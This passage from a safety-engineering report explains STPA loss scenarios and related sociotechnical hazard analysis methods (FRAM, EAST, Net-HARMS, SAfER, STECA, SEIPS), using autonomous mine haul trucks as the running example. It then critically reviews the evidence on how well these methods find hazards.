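### Step 4: loss scenarios and requirements

In step 4, the team works out why each unsafe control action might occur, because a rule that the editor must not release an unmarked road is of little use if the editor cannot tell which roads are unmarked. The possible causes are those that STAMP recognises, including breakdowns, bad procedures and false process models. If the process model is false, the team must also explain what was wrong with the feedback.

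Here is a scenario for M-2. A survey crew maps a new loop in the afternoon, and the editor's screen lists it as ready. The sign crew is busy elsewhere. Nothing on the screen shows whether a junction has signs, so the editor assumes that this one does and releases the loop before the night shift. The control room sends a truck round it, and a water cart driver who has used the road all week expects the truck to go straight on. WorkSafe WA found the mine's procedures for planning and assigning roads inadequate without saying exactly how, so this is one possible explanation among several. It leads to these requirements:

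- The fleet software must block the release of a road until somebody at the junction has confirmed that the signs and markings are in place.
- Crewed drivers must receive notice of a new road before the first truck uses it.
- Mine management must compare a sample of the confirmations with the actual junctions.

The last requirement guards against the kind of drift Rasmussen described. If an excavator is waiting, somebody will sooner or later confirm the signs without leaving the office.

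For T-3, suppose the truck's software looks for obstacles only along the path that it is about to follow. An oncoming water cart is in the other lane, so the software ignores it until the truck is about to turn across that lane. By then the gap is too short. A truck travelling at speed v, with a delay t before the brakes take effect and a deceleration a, needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. If the delay is 1 second and the deceleration is 2 metres per second squared (both invented for the example), a truck at 40 km/h needs about 42 metres and a truck at 20 km/h needs about 13. Nothing has failed in this scenario. The sensors, the software and the brakes all do what their specifications require, and the requirements that follow are about design:

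- The software must treat an oncoming vehicle as an obstacle if the truck's planned turn crosses that vehicle's lane.
- Before such a turn, the truck must slow down until it can stop within the distance at which its sensors reliably detect a vehicle.

If the detector is a learned one, the second requirement is harder to meet, because somebody has to establish what "reliably" means for it.

The team must also consider safe commands that don't reach the wheels correctly, or that reach them but don't have the intended effect. For example, the software may brake in time but the truck may slide. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the truck would need about 73 metres to stop from 40 km/h. The water may come from road watering as well as rain. Hassall and colleagues note that overwatering a road can cost vehicles their grip and leave pools that trigger the sensors, while underwatering leaves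 dust that interferes with the sensors. A water cart driver can therefore increase a truck's stopping distance by applying slightly too much water, and the control room has to know about it to restrict the trucks' speed.

Single factors such as "wet road", "sensor fault" or "no signs" are not adequate entries in this step. Leveson and Thomas describe listing single factors as the most common mistake here, because it hides how factors combine and makes the analysis resemble an FMEA.

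### Thomas's 2024 scenario procedure

Step 4 is the loosest part of the method. Berger finds the *STPA Handbook* rather vague about it, and two analysts who start from the same unsafe control action can easily pursue different causes and stop at different points. John Thomas, one of the *Handbook*'s two authors, has since developed a stricter procedure. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, sorts scenarios into four classes, according to where in the control loop things first go wrong. The analyst fills in a template for each class. For M-2, the results might look like this:

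| Class | Scenario | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controller behaviour | The editor releases the loop although the feedback correctly shows that it has no signs | The written procedure asks only for a survey |
| 2. Feedback | The loop has no signs, but the feedback to the editor does not show this | A photograph shows the next junction |
| 3. Control path | The editor does not release the loop, but the trucks receive a release | A bulk upload includes draft roads |
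| 4. Controlled process | The trucks receive no release, but one drives round the loop anyway | A positioning error puts the truck on the wrong road |

If the unsafe control action is a missing command, the analyst reverses the conditions in the last two classes. For T-1, in class 3 the software gives the brake command but the brakes do not receive it, and in class 4 the brakes receive it but the truck does not slow down.

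In the *Handbook*'s procedure, the analyst works backwards from the unsafe control action through a long list of possible causes. In the new procedure, the analyst works from the top down, looking for a solution to each of the four broad scenarios and adding detail only to those without one. For example, the trucks' own software could reject any release that lacks a confirmation from the junction. This check would deal with most of class 3, whether the stray release came from a bulk upload, a colleague's account or an intruder, so the team would not need to list every way a stray release could arise.

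For scenarios that do need more detail, the analyst asks why the component would behave this way, assuming first that something has failed and then that nothing has. Thomas demonstrates this with the Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signal. If the leg sensor worked as specified, the analyst has to ask what could shake the legs in mid-air, and an engineer who knows the landing sequence could answer. The reasoning is good, but it is easier to follow when one already knows the cause.

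Class 1 has its own prompts, which cover the controller's responsibilities, decision rules, process model, way of interpreting inputs, operating mode and other inputs. These prompts help in analysing human controllers as well as software. For example, if the editor is also responsible for keeping every excavator supplied with roads, releasing the loop early may look like good work.

Thomas reports that the procedure takes longer to teach and that it is unclear whether it takes longer to perform, but he claims that it gives more consistent results, less repetition and a clear stopping point. He lists 14 applications since 2016, including work with Google and Qualcomm, and says that the procedure found previously overlooked scenarios in every one. This is encouraging, but six of the 14 are MIT theses, he took part in several of the others, and a second review of almost any analysis will find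 something new. A fair test would compare a group using the new procedure with a group given the same extra time to use the old one.

He also suggests that the formal structure could allow mathematical proofs of coverage. As with the four types of unsafe control action, such a proof would cover the classes but not the reasons within them. Someone would still have to think of each reason, such as the photograph of the wrong junction. Thomas advises analysts to take their "why" questions to people who know the system, who at a mine would include the sign crew.

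### What the team has at the end

An STPA produces a list of constraints and requirements, each traceable to the losses. For example, the rule that the fleet software must block an unconfirmed release comes from the scenario about the editor's screen, which explains M-2. M-2 can lead to H-1, which can lead to death, damage or lost haulage time. Testers can also use these links to decide what to test. Here, a tester enters a road with an unsigned junction, tries to release it, and checks that the software blocks the release.

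The trail is most useful when something changes. For example, Hassall and colleagues considered the future arrival of autonomous water carts. Junction signs do not help a vehicle that cannot read them, so the team would use the trail to find every requirement that relies on a driver seeing a sign or hearing the radio, and rework those without restarting the analysis.

The team has more options for acting on the list early in the design. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 estimate that engineers make 70 to 90 per cent of safety-related design decisions at the concept stage. Before the loop is built, the mine can move it so that trucks never turn across oncoming traffic. Once the road exists, signs and speed limits are cheaper than moving it, but they depend on people and software acting correctly every night.

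STPA does not estimate probabilities, such as how often an editor will release an unmarked road or how often a water cart will be coming when it happens. Other methods do work towards such numbers. An aviation document from SAE, an engineering standards body, gives the example of a requirement that total loss of wheel braking during landing or a rejected take-off occur less than five times in ten million flights. Leveson and Thomas object to such figures for software, here as in fault trees, and add that teams often dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely when there are reasonable ways for them to occur.

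They suggest ranking the results by the losses they trace to, but that would do little to separate the results at this mine, because three of the four hazards can kill somebody. Berger adds a score called the Risk Priority Number to pick out the most critical results. The score is usually calculated by multiplying ratings for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, so the team still has to estimate likelihood.

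## What other methods analyse the whole work system?

*Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* (Waterson, Robertson and colleagues, 2015) traces the term "sociotechnical system" to the Tavistock Institute in London, where Eric Trist and Fred Emery studied how skill and working methods affected output in coal mines. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and with each other, have since built many methods on the idea. STPA starts with losses and the commands that could cause them, but most of these methods start elsewhere, such as with the ordinary variation in a job, the messages people exchange, or the habits drivers pick up. Each of these starting points adds something to the analysis of the autonomous haul trucks.

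### FRAM

FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, traces how ordinary variation in work combines to cause problems. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, began developing it around 2000. According to Patriarca (2020), the last two letters of FRAM stood for "Accident Model" when it was first described in 2004, but people now also use the method for design and task analysis. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, gives guidance on it in *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024).

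*The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) starts from the fact that people adapt their instructions to the time, tools and information they have, which Rasmussen also stressed. These adjustments are approximate and nearly always good enough, but occasionally they lead to an accident. An analyst should therefore work out how a job normally goes well before trying to explain how it went wrong, and should describe the work as people do it, which may differ from how managers imagine it. A water cart driver who sprays a little extra on a hot, windy night is doing the job well, because dust interferes with the trucks' sensors.

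The analyst describes the work as a set of functions, each written as a verb phrase such as "to water the road". A person, an organisation or a machine may carry out a function. Each function has up to six aspects, shown here for "to drive a truck round the loop".

| Aspect | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | A route assignment |
| Output | The result | A truck in position at the excavator |
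| Precondition | What must be true before the function starts | A released loop with signs at its junction |
| Resource | What the function uses up, or needs while it runs | Fuel, a road surface with enough grip |
| Control | What regulates the function | The speed limit, the digital map |
| Time | When, in what order or for how long it happens | The excavator's loading schedule |

In a FRAM model, every aspect of a function under study, apart from its output, must be the output of some other function. Hollnagel illustrates this rule with instant noodles. The cook waits two to three minutes, but no function in the first version of the model supplies that figure, so the analyst has to add "to read the instructions". At the mine, the road's grip must also be the output of a function, which leads the analyst to add "to water the road". The STPA reached the wet road only in its last step, as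 a reason why braking might not work, whereas the water cart appears in a FRAM model as soon as the analyst lists what a truck needs in order to drive. The model could grow forever in this way, so the analyst may treat a function, such as writing the mine's traffic rules, as background, meaning that its output stays constant for the length of the job.

The analyst next describes how each output can vary in timing and precision. An output can arrive too early, on time, too late or not at all. It can also be precise, acceptable or imprecise, depending on what the next function needs. An output may vary because of the function itself (a tired driver), its surroundings (a hot night) or the outputs it receives from earlier functions. By default, Hollnagel assumes that people's performance varies quickly and widely, that organisations' performance varies slowly but widely, and that technology hardly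 varies at all. He allows analysts to drop the last assumption when they have a reason, as they would at this mine, where the learned obstacle detector gets worse in dust.

The model shows only which functions could affect one another. To look for trouble, the analyst chooses a particular situation, such as a busy night with one person in the control room, and works out how the outputs would vary in it. Suppose the mine plans for trucks to approach the loop at 30 km/h on a road where they can decelerate at 2 metres per second squared, after the same 1-second delay as before. (All these figures are invented.)

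| Situation | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| As planned | 26 metres |
| The cart sprays generously, and deceleration falls to 1.5 | 31 metres |
| The control room sets the speed restriction late, and the truck arrives at 40 km/h | 42 metres |
| Both | 52 metres |

If the truck can detect a vehicle round the bend at 45 metres, the two variations are harmful only in combination. Together they add 27 metres, whereas their separate effects sum to 22 metres. An investigator who examined only the driver or only the controller might find nothing they would call an error.

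Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, by loose analogy with the way small, well-timed pushes can build up a large swing. Variations can also cancel out. If the control room knows that the road is wet and slows the trucks further, they can still stop in time. Recommendations from a FRAM analysis therefore cover ways to monitor variation, dampen it or, where it helps, encourage it. At the mine, the cart could report automatically where it has sprayed, or its driver could leave the approach to the junction drier. The arithmetic above is an addition to the method, which Hollnagel describes as more qualitative than quantitative because there is no accepted way to express variability in numbers.

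Two of his claims for FRAM go too far. The first is that FRAM, unlike most other methods, has no built-in model of how systems work. Its principle that success and failure arise in the same way is itself a view of how accidents happen, and it directs attention to variation. The Mars Polar Lander's software would have cut the engines every time it received the same signal, so an analyst who assumed that technology is stable might have left it in the background. The second claim is that the method ensures a complete model wherever the analyst begins. It ensures only that every aspect somebody has listed has a source. If nobody lists grip as a resource, the model will omit the water cart.

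### EAST Broken Links

Many accidents happen because information never reaches the person who needs it. Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) represents a system as three networks. The social network connects people, organisations and machines, the task network connects activities, and the information network connects the things that somebody needs to know. In *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, Stanton and Harvey predict risks by removing links from these networks.

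They studied a Royal Navy exercise in which Hawk jets fly low over the sea to imitate missiles attacking a ship. They used official documents and interviews with an expert to draw a social network of seven agents and 19 links, a task network of ten tasks and 12 links, and an information network of 25 items. They then broke each social and task link in turn and asked what would happen if each item of information that should have crossed it did not. They left the information network intact, reasoning that information goes missing only when an agent or a task fails to pass it on.

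The analysis identified 137 risks, and each published example is paired with a countermeasure. One risk was that pilots might not report near misses to the duty holder, the person accountable for risks to life. The expert confirmed that pilots differ in what they consider a near miss. The total somewhat overstates the number of distinct risks, because it counts a pilot's failure to report how likely a risk is separately from a failure to report how severe it is.

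Stanton and Harvey's most interesting finding was that a safety measure had moved risk from one group to another. The Navy had raised the minimum height for the jets, which protected the pilots but gave the ship's crew less realistic practice against low-flying missiles. However, this consequence already appears in the AcciMap they drew as background to the case, so they did not need to break any links to find it.

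At the mine, a team could model a break in the link from the crewed drivers to the control room. This link carries emergency calls and routine reports of soft edges, spilled rock and wet ramps. Without the routine reports, the controllers would leave the speed limits unchanged. Mining staff at a workshop run by Hassall and colleagues were worried about overloaded radio, and suggested showing people how many calls were waiting for the controller. Overload is most likely when several trucks have stopped at once, so routine reports would tend to go missing at those times.

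Stanton and Harvey broke one link at a time and left combinations of broken links to later research. This matters at a mine, where the failure of a single communications trailer can break many links at once, as it did before the near miss with the two stopped trucks. However, the method can be applied to systems that do not exist yet. Salmon, Baber and colleagues, in *When tomorrow comes*, applied it to an imagined combat aircraft controlled by artificial general intelligence.

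### Net-HARMS

Net-HARMS, the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System, identifies risks that arise when other risks interact. Dallat, Salmon and Goode designed it for practitioners and first applied it to a camping and rafting programme. The analyst breaks the work down into tasks, including those of planners and managers, and draws a network showing which tasks affect one another. The analyst then uses a set of prompts to list what could go wrong with each task, such as somebody leaving it out, doing it late or doing it badly. In a second pass, the analyst considers how each of these task risks would affect the connected tasks. Dallat and colleagues call the resulting risks emergent risks.

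Two entries from the haulage workshop show what the second pass can add. When a controller restarts a truck that has stopped because of a fault or an obstacle, the truck usually moves some distance before it recognises obstacles again. When a staff member escorts a vehicle that has no tracking equipment, that vehicle may stray outside the zone that protects the escort. The participants recorded these problems in different tables, under different methods. Together, the problems could place an untracked vehicle in front of a restarting truck, where it would not appear on the map or be detected by the truck's sensors. One remedy would be to forbid restarts near an escort.

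The second pass depends heavily on the network. Thirty task risks make 435 possible pairs, so a team has to concentrate on the tasks it has connected. Restarting a truck and escorting a visitor seem unrelated, for example, and a team that drew no line between them would probably not compare their risks.

### SAfER

Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER) is a method for working out the different ways people might do a job. Procedures describe one way, but people usually know several. Maureen Hassall, who led the mining study, helped develop SAfER.

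A SAfER team first lists what people need to notice to judge whether the operation is safe, such as a truck's mode, its intended path and the state of the road. It then considers seven general strategies people may use: avoid or postpone a task, act intuitively, guess, imitate what worked before, choose by cues, follow the procedure, or reason it through. For each strategy, the team records a plausible action, its consequences, and whether the design should promote, prevent or tolerate it. The nine industry participants in the haulage workshop had time for only the first four strategies but still produced some useful entries.

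| Strategy | What drivers might do | Possible consequence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuition | Take a line through corners that avoids the trucks' projected paths | Trucks keep moving | Promote |
| Intuition | Park in a truck's way, trusting the controls to stop it | Collision if the controls fail | Prevent |
| Guessing | Guess whether to go before a truck's reserved path reaches them | The truck slows down | Tolerate |
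| Imitation | Assume that trucks will follow the existing wheel tracks | Collision if a truck changes its path | Prevent |

The finding about wheel tracks adds to the haul-truck case. A driver who relies on wheel tracks instead of the screen will usually be right, but not when the control room sends a truck round a new loop that has no tracks yet. This is close to what happened to the water cart.

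The "promote" verdict needs reconsidering for the same reason. The participants noted that drivers eventually no longer need the screen to avoid the projected paths. This habit keeps production going while the roads stay the same, but it could put drivers in a truck's path when somebody changes the map. The mine might do better to promote the habit and also give drivers an unmistakable warning of every map change.

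### STECA

STECA, or Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, is related to STPA and is meant for projects that have little more than a document describing how the future system should operate. Cody Fleming developed it in a doctoral thesis at MIT in 2015 and tried it on plans for managing air traffic. The analyst reads the document statement by statement and records what each one implies about who the controller is, what it controls, what commands it can give and what feedback it gets. Together, these records form a rough control structure.

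The analyst then checks that each controller has a goal, a way to act, a model of the process and a way to observe it. The analyst also looks for safety responsibilities that nobody holds, that conflict or that several controllers share.

Suppose a concept document for the mine makes trucks responsible for avoiding crewed vehicles and, twenty pages later, makes crewed drivers responsible for keeping clear of trucks. Two controllers then have the same responsibility, and it is unclear who gives way at a junction. The team could settle this in an afternoon, before anyone had written software or built a road. STECA can only be as good as the document, though, and a concept document describes work as its writers imagine it, so it would not show that drivers follow wheel tracks.

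### Extensions to STPA for human controllers

Basic STPA models a human controller much like a computer, with a process model and a way of choosing actions. Megan France's 2017 MIT thesis, *Engineering for Humans*, presents a more detailed model. Analysts using it consider how a person chooses an action, what the person believes, and how those beliefs formed or changed. The three kinds of belief concern the state of the process, its behaviour and its environment.

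At the mine, the water cart driver could have known exactly where the truck was and still have been wrong about where it would go next or how quickly it could stop. A more accurate display of the truck's position would correct only a false belief about its state. A clear indication of the coming turn, or a demonstration of how far a loaded truck travels while braking, could correct a false belief about its behaviour.

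Such prompts are of limited use to an engineer who knows little about attention, memory or trust. Harrington warns in the 2025 thesis *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* that analysts without human factors expertise may miss critical interactions, and provides a procedure for using human factors concepts in the search for loss scenarios. Harrington demonstrates the procedure on over-the-counter laboratory tests in the United States, but one demonstration does not show how much it would help the untrained analysts it is meant for.

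Shipping has a more elaborate extension. In January 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships*, combined STPA with HFACS, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. They studied ships that keep a small crew aboard while a remote operation centre controls them, and five experts helped to identify the hazards, unsafe control actions and causes. The team first finds an unsafe control action in the usual way, then traces it through the four levels of HFACS. Their example is an operator who gives a collision-avoidance command too late:

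- **Unsafe act:** The operator makes a decision late.
- **Precondition:** Too much information and a cluttered screen have weakened the operator's grasp of the situation.
- **Supervision:** Simulator training was inadequate, and nobody monitored the operator's workload closely enough.
- **Organisation:** The company put throughput ahead of the control centre's design and the management of fatigue.

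This gives a team four places to intervene, and a shipping company could act on all of them. But the example is hypothetical, and the classification has a category at every level, so an analyst will tend to find something to put in each. An STPA team can include supervisors and managers as controllers, as the mine's control structure did, so Zhang and colleagues overstate their case when they say that STPA alone would leave such human and organisational factors unaddressed. Stanton and Harvey would object to the classification itself, because they argue that lists of human errors are a poor fit with a systems view and prefer to ask what information was not communicated.

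Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, offer a method separate from STPA but with a similar scope. They draw the human and the machine as two loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and examine every point where one loop passes something to the other. For the machine's output, they ask about accuracy, bias, variability (whether the same input gives the same answer), stability (whether a small change in the input gives a very different answer), uncertainty and robustness near the edge of the operational design domain. For the human, they ask whether the person will use the output as its designers intended, misuse it, abuse it or ignore it.

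In their invented example, an AI assistant recommends a landing order to an air traffic controller who is trying to fit in an unplanned arrival. If the recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand, the controller may stop reading it or accept it without understanding it. The same could happen in a water cart if a truck's projected path flickered on the screen each time the software replanned. These questions suit learned functions better than a general prompt about wrong feedback does. The next step is to trace each failure through the rest of the system, which Larwood and colleagues leave largely to the analyst's judgement.

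### SEIPS and the York review

All these methods work better if someone first studies how the work is actually done. Health researchers often do this with SEIPS, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety, a model that divides a work system into people, tasks, tools and technology, organisation, physical environment and external environment. Researchers observe and interview staff, then describe the six elements and how they affect one another. The team can use this description as the basis for a hazard analysis.

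For the water cart, the elements would include a night-shift driver; the tasks of spraying, steering and listening to the radio; a display in the cab; the shift's staffing; and darkness and dust. The workshop participants observed that glare, scratches and dust can make such a display hard to read, that it can lag or show the wrong part of the mine, and that a driver can look at it too much or too little. The control structure included the display only as a feedback channel. A SEIPS study would also consider that the driver cannot watch the display and the dark road at the same time.

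In *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) found that only one of 22 projects supported by a University of York programme had applied a method to understand the wider work system. The projects covered subjects from fruit-picking robots to drones in mines. In the one exception, ASSIST, researchers used SEIPS to study how the Welsh Ambulance Service might use an AI platform already piloted in Copenhagen, and based their recommendations on the result.

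Some of the other projects did use methods covered in this report. A car project applied STPA and FRAM to develop requirements for resilience, and projects on quarrying machines and cobots used STPA to look for hazards. Preston and colleagues also found that the label "human-centred" can be misleading. One project applied it to a framework built around a neural network that predicts how drivers will take over from an automated car, but the work did not cover the wider system.

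The 22 projects were research projects, so the figure of one in 22 does not estimate industry practice. Some, such as a legal study of autonomous ships and work on algorithms aboard satellites, may not have needed a study of working practices. The reviewers also judged with hindsight where a wider study would have helped, and did not show that any project had missed a particular hazard. Still, the programme existed to advance safety assurance, and ordinary product teams are unlikely to study the work system more often than its projects did.

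A team with limited time will not use all of these methods, and its choice depends mainly on what it wants to know and what resources it has. Hassall and colleagues suggest a hybrid in which the team draws an interaction diagram as in STPA, looks for failures in each interaction, and then uses a refined SAfER to examine what people might do.

| Question | Method | Starting material |
|---|---|---|
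| Which commands could be unsafe, and when? | STPA | Losses and a control structure |
| Why might a person give an unsafe command? | STPA with a human-controller extension | Unsafe control actions |
| Does the concept leave gaps or overlaps in responsibility? | STECA | An early concept document |
| How could ordinary variations combine? | FRAM | An account of normal work |
| What follows if information does not arrive? | EAST Broken Links | Networks of agents, tasks and information |
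| What happens when two task risks meet? | Net-HARMS | A network of tasks |
| What might people do besides following the procedure? | SAfER | Experienced staff |
| What does the job consist of now? | SEIPS | Observation and interviews |

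## Do these methods find hazards that other methods miss?

Users of STPA often report finding extra hazards. A fair test of that claim would give separate teams the same information, time and training, assign each team a different method, and check the results against hazards known to be real. Few studies come close to this, partly because of custom. Occupational psychologists expect their selection tests to be reliable, but *Making ergonomics accountable* (2021) describes that expectation as "still somewhat alien to Ergonomics" (also called human factors).

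### The FAA evaluation

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024; reissued 2025) describes an evaluation sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The participants were experts from the FAA, ICAO, NASA and the European and Brazilian aviation authorities (EASA and ANAC), and more than 80 per cent of them had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. They learned STPA in meetings and workshops, then applied it to real systems that had already been through the industry's standard safety process. They found out only afterwards which problems had emerged when those systems were in service.

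Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found real flaws in design, requirements, operations and human interactions that independent teams using the standard methods had overlooked. They do not name the systems or say how many flaws the participants found or missed.

Hiding the later problems was a good precaution, but the choice of systems favoured STPA. The standard process had already missed the flaws used as the test, so STPA could only equal it or do better. A balanced set would have included systems in which the standard process had caught a serious flaw, to test whether people using STPA would catch it too.

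The rest of the evidence is opinion. In a questionnaire at the end, more than two-thirds of respondents agreed on every question, and all of them said STPA was better than current methods at identifying critical assumptions about people and automation. About 70 other FAA staff had given similarly favourable answers after three earlier classes. These people know the standard process well, so their views deserve some weight. But they had just taken a course in the new method, and at least one was a firm convert, who complained of the regulators' "ignorance and unwillingness to consider the true benefits of STPA until now". Neither author was neutral, since Thomas co-wrote the *STPA Handbook* and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors.

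The evaluation was also fairly small. It involved about 20 FAA experts, plus experts from the other agencies. None of them spoke officially for their employers, and they did not try STPA on a full certification project.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control. Boeing's engineers had considered unwanted commands from this software before the aircraft entered service, but assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct them.

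An STPA team would have had several chances to question that assumption. Its table of unsafe control actions would probably have included "the software pushes the nose down when the aircraft is not close to a stall". The team would then have asked what could make the software's process model wrong, which would have led them to the sensor. It would also have treated the pilots as controllers and asked what they would conclude from several alerts at once. However, a team that was confident in the pilots could have recorded Boeing's assumption without questioning it.

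The FAA evaluation did not test which of these would have happened. Participants discussed the accidents, the flaws and how the original assessments had overlooked them, then said whether STPA would catch the problems more reliably than current practice. Most said it would, although some had missed part of the discussions. In their executive summary, Thomas and Van Houdt say most participants believed this, but elsewhere they list it as something the participants found.

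People who have just heard how an accident happened are poor judges of whether they would have foreseen it. A real test would give the original design documents to analysts who had never heard of the crashes, but such analysts would be hard to find now. Thomas and Van Houdt also mention regulators and industry groups that used STPA to identify the aircraft's weaknesses before they received the investigators' findings. That would be better evidence, but they give no details, and anyone who began after the first crash would have known roughly where to look.

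### Blind tests and separate teams

Some of the 60 aviation uses of STPA that Thomas and Van Houdt summarise had a stronger study design than the questionnaire. In a comparison that Thomas presented in 2020, separate teams of professionals applied STPA, fault tree analysis or FMEA to a cooling system with automatic controls and human operators. The teams did not know that the real system had suffered catastrophic events. Only STPA identified the flaws behind those events, including automation that was unsafe in certain conditions, unstated assumptions about the operators and faulty procedures.

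This comes close to a fair test, but it covered only one system, whose flaws were the kind STPA targets. FMEA might have done better on a system where a corroded valve caused the accident.

In 2014, Fletcher, of Rolls-Royce, presented an STPA of an airliner's engine control system that had already passed its safety reviews and flown for two years. The analysis found a subtle failure with potentially catastrophic effects and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and the company made several late design changes. In two later in-service incidents, the software in similar control systems developed without STPA shut down both of an aircraft's engines. Thomas and Van Houdt say that both incidents happened exactly as the analysis had predicted, and that the changes made after the second matched the analysis's recommendations.

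The analysis was done years before the incidents, so hindsight cannot explain the result. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that STPA can find serious hazards that the standard process misses. But it is one success, reported by an advocate, and there is no comparable list of analyses that failed to predict an incident.

Johnson's 2017 study, from MIT and the US Air Force, compared two analyses of a drone that detects and avoids other aircraft. One team of experts used STPA and another used functional hazard analysis, in which the analyst considers what would happen if each function of an aircraft stopped or went wrong. Johnson distinguished nine types of unsafe coordination between controllers. The functional hazard analysis completely missed five types, which accounted for about 45 per cent of the known scenarios. It also missed 55 per cent of the scenarios of the other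 four types. These figures imply that it found about a quarter of the known scenarios (0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.25).

But Johnson used STPA with an extension designed for coordination problems, and the scenarios that the other team missed came from the STPA results, so the older method had little chance of scoring well. Comparing the methods would also require the number of hazards that only the functional hazard analysis found.

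None of the 60 summaries mentions a hazard that an older method found and STPA missed. However, most of them describe presentations at the annual workshop for STPA users, and few people go to such an event to present the method's failures.

Comparisons in other industries give a more mixed picture. Gomola and Utne (2024), in *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security*, summarise several:

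- Two reviews of methods for autonomous ships concluded that STPA could cover the most important hazards.
- Researchers who applied STPA, HAZOP, FMEA and FRAM to a car's automatic braking found advantages and disadvantages in each.
- A study of mobile robots found STPA superior to bowtie analysis, which maps the causes and consequences of one unwanted event, but recommended using both.
- An analysis of an underwater vehicle found that STPA gave a good basis for quantitative risk models, and that HAZOP and a preliminary hazard analysis usefully complemented it.

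Gomola and Utne consider STPA's guidance on software failures inadequate and propose an extension to address this. Hassall and colleagues screened more than 600 papers, kept 20, and called the comparisons between traditional and newer methods "quite equivocal".

### The Queensland mining workshops

Hassall and colleagues then ran their own comparison at the University of Queensland. They held three workshops: the one on autonomous haulage, one on automated longwall mining, in which a machine cuts coal along a wide underground face, and one on a remotely operated coal-processing plant. Eight or nine people from the industry attended each. In a single day, every group applied HAZID, FMECA, SAfER and STPA to its case. HAZID is a guided discussion in which people list hazards largely from experience, and FMECA is FMEA with a rating of how critical each failure is.

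The researchers found that the four methods produced similar information and that none was effective enough alone. Afterwards, participants in the longwall and processing-plant workshops rated each method from 1 to 5.

| Method | Mean effectiveness | Mean ease of learning |
|---|---|---|
| SAfER | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| STPA | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.70 | 3.63 |

These differences are too small to support a ranking. Only two to five people rated each method in each workshop, and no such ratings are available from the haulage workshop. If two or three people had given SAfER one point less, its lead over FMECA would have disappeared. The ratings also measure what people thought of a method after about an hour, which may have little to do with how many real hazards it would find.

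Hassall and colleagues also measured how closely the raters agreed, on a scale from 0 (all ratings the same) to 1 (ratings spread evenly over all five values). The raters agreed most closely on STPA's effectiveness, and the researchers suggested that STPA might overtake SAfER in a larger trial, though they called this a clue rather than hard evidence. With three raters, the measure cannot exceed about 0.68 even if they all disagree, so small groups tend to appear to agree more than they do.

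Another problem is that all three workshops began with HAZID and ended with STPA, after participants had been discussing the same case for hours. This could have helped STPA, because they could reuse hazards they had already found, or harmed it, because they were tired and had less left to discover. Varying the order between workshops would have given some idea of the effect. Familiarity probably mattered too, since about half of the participants had training in HAZID and FMECA, but none had any in SAfER or STPA.

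### Hits, misses and false alarms

Other researchers have scored the methods against a benchmark instead of asking for opinions. The benchmark is usually a list of hazards drawn up by experts. The scoring uses signal detection theory, which has roots in early work on radar, where an operator must decide whether a blip is an aircraft or noise.

Suppose a checklist for a mine lists 100 possible risks and experts consider 20 of them credible. An analyst picks out 18. (These numbers are invented.)

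| | Experts consider it credible | Experts do not |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst picks it | 12 hits (H) | 6 false alarms (FA) |
| Analyst leaves it out | 8 misses (M) | 74 correct rejections (CR) |

The hit rate is the share of credible risks that the analyst finds: H / (H + M) = 12/20 = 0.60. The false alarm rate is the share of the other risks that the analyst wrongly includes: FA / (FA + CR) = 6/80 = 0.075.

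Neither rate is enough by itself, since an analyst who ticked every box would have a perfect hit rate. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) combines all four numbers:

MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √[(H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M)]

Here the score is (12 × 74 − 6 × 8) / √(18 × 20 × 80 × 82), or 840/1,537, which is about 0.55. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the experts, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the analyst got everything wrong. In this research, 0.2 counts as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong.

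A longer checklist can lower the false alarm rate without any improvement in the analysis. If the checklist had 1,000 entries, with the same 20 credible ones, and the analyst picked the same 18, the rate would fall from 7.5 per cent to 0.6 per cent.

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, applied these measures to STPA, EAST Broken Links and Net-HARMS. They tested reliability by checking whether analysts got the same results when repeating an analysis, and validity by comparing the results with an outside standard. All three methods scored weak to moderate on both, with no statistically significant differences between them. A small study can easily miss a real difference, so this does not prove that the methods are equally good. STPA identified the most risks, but its longer list may simply contain more false alarms.

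In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023) added FRAM to the comparison and tested the methods on an invented workplace with hazardous manual tasks. STPA performed best overall against a benchmark analysis, with the highest hit rate, the highest MCC and the second-lowest false alarm rate. However, each of the four analysts used only one method, so the result may reflect the skill of the analyst who used STPA. Separating the method's effect from the analyst's skill would have required each analyst to use several methods, or several analysts to use each method.

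Paul Salmon, who took part in both studies, helped to create Net-HARMS, and Neville Stanton, who took part in the first, helped to develop EAST Broken Links. Unlike the researchers who did the FAA evaluation, they had no obvious reason to favour STPA, which makes these results more credible.

### How far analysts differ

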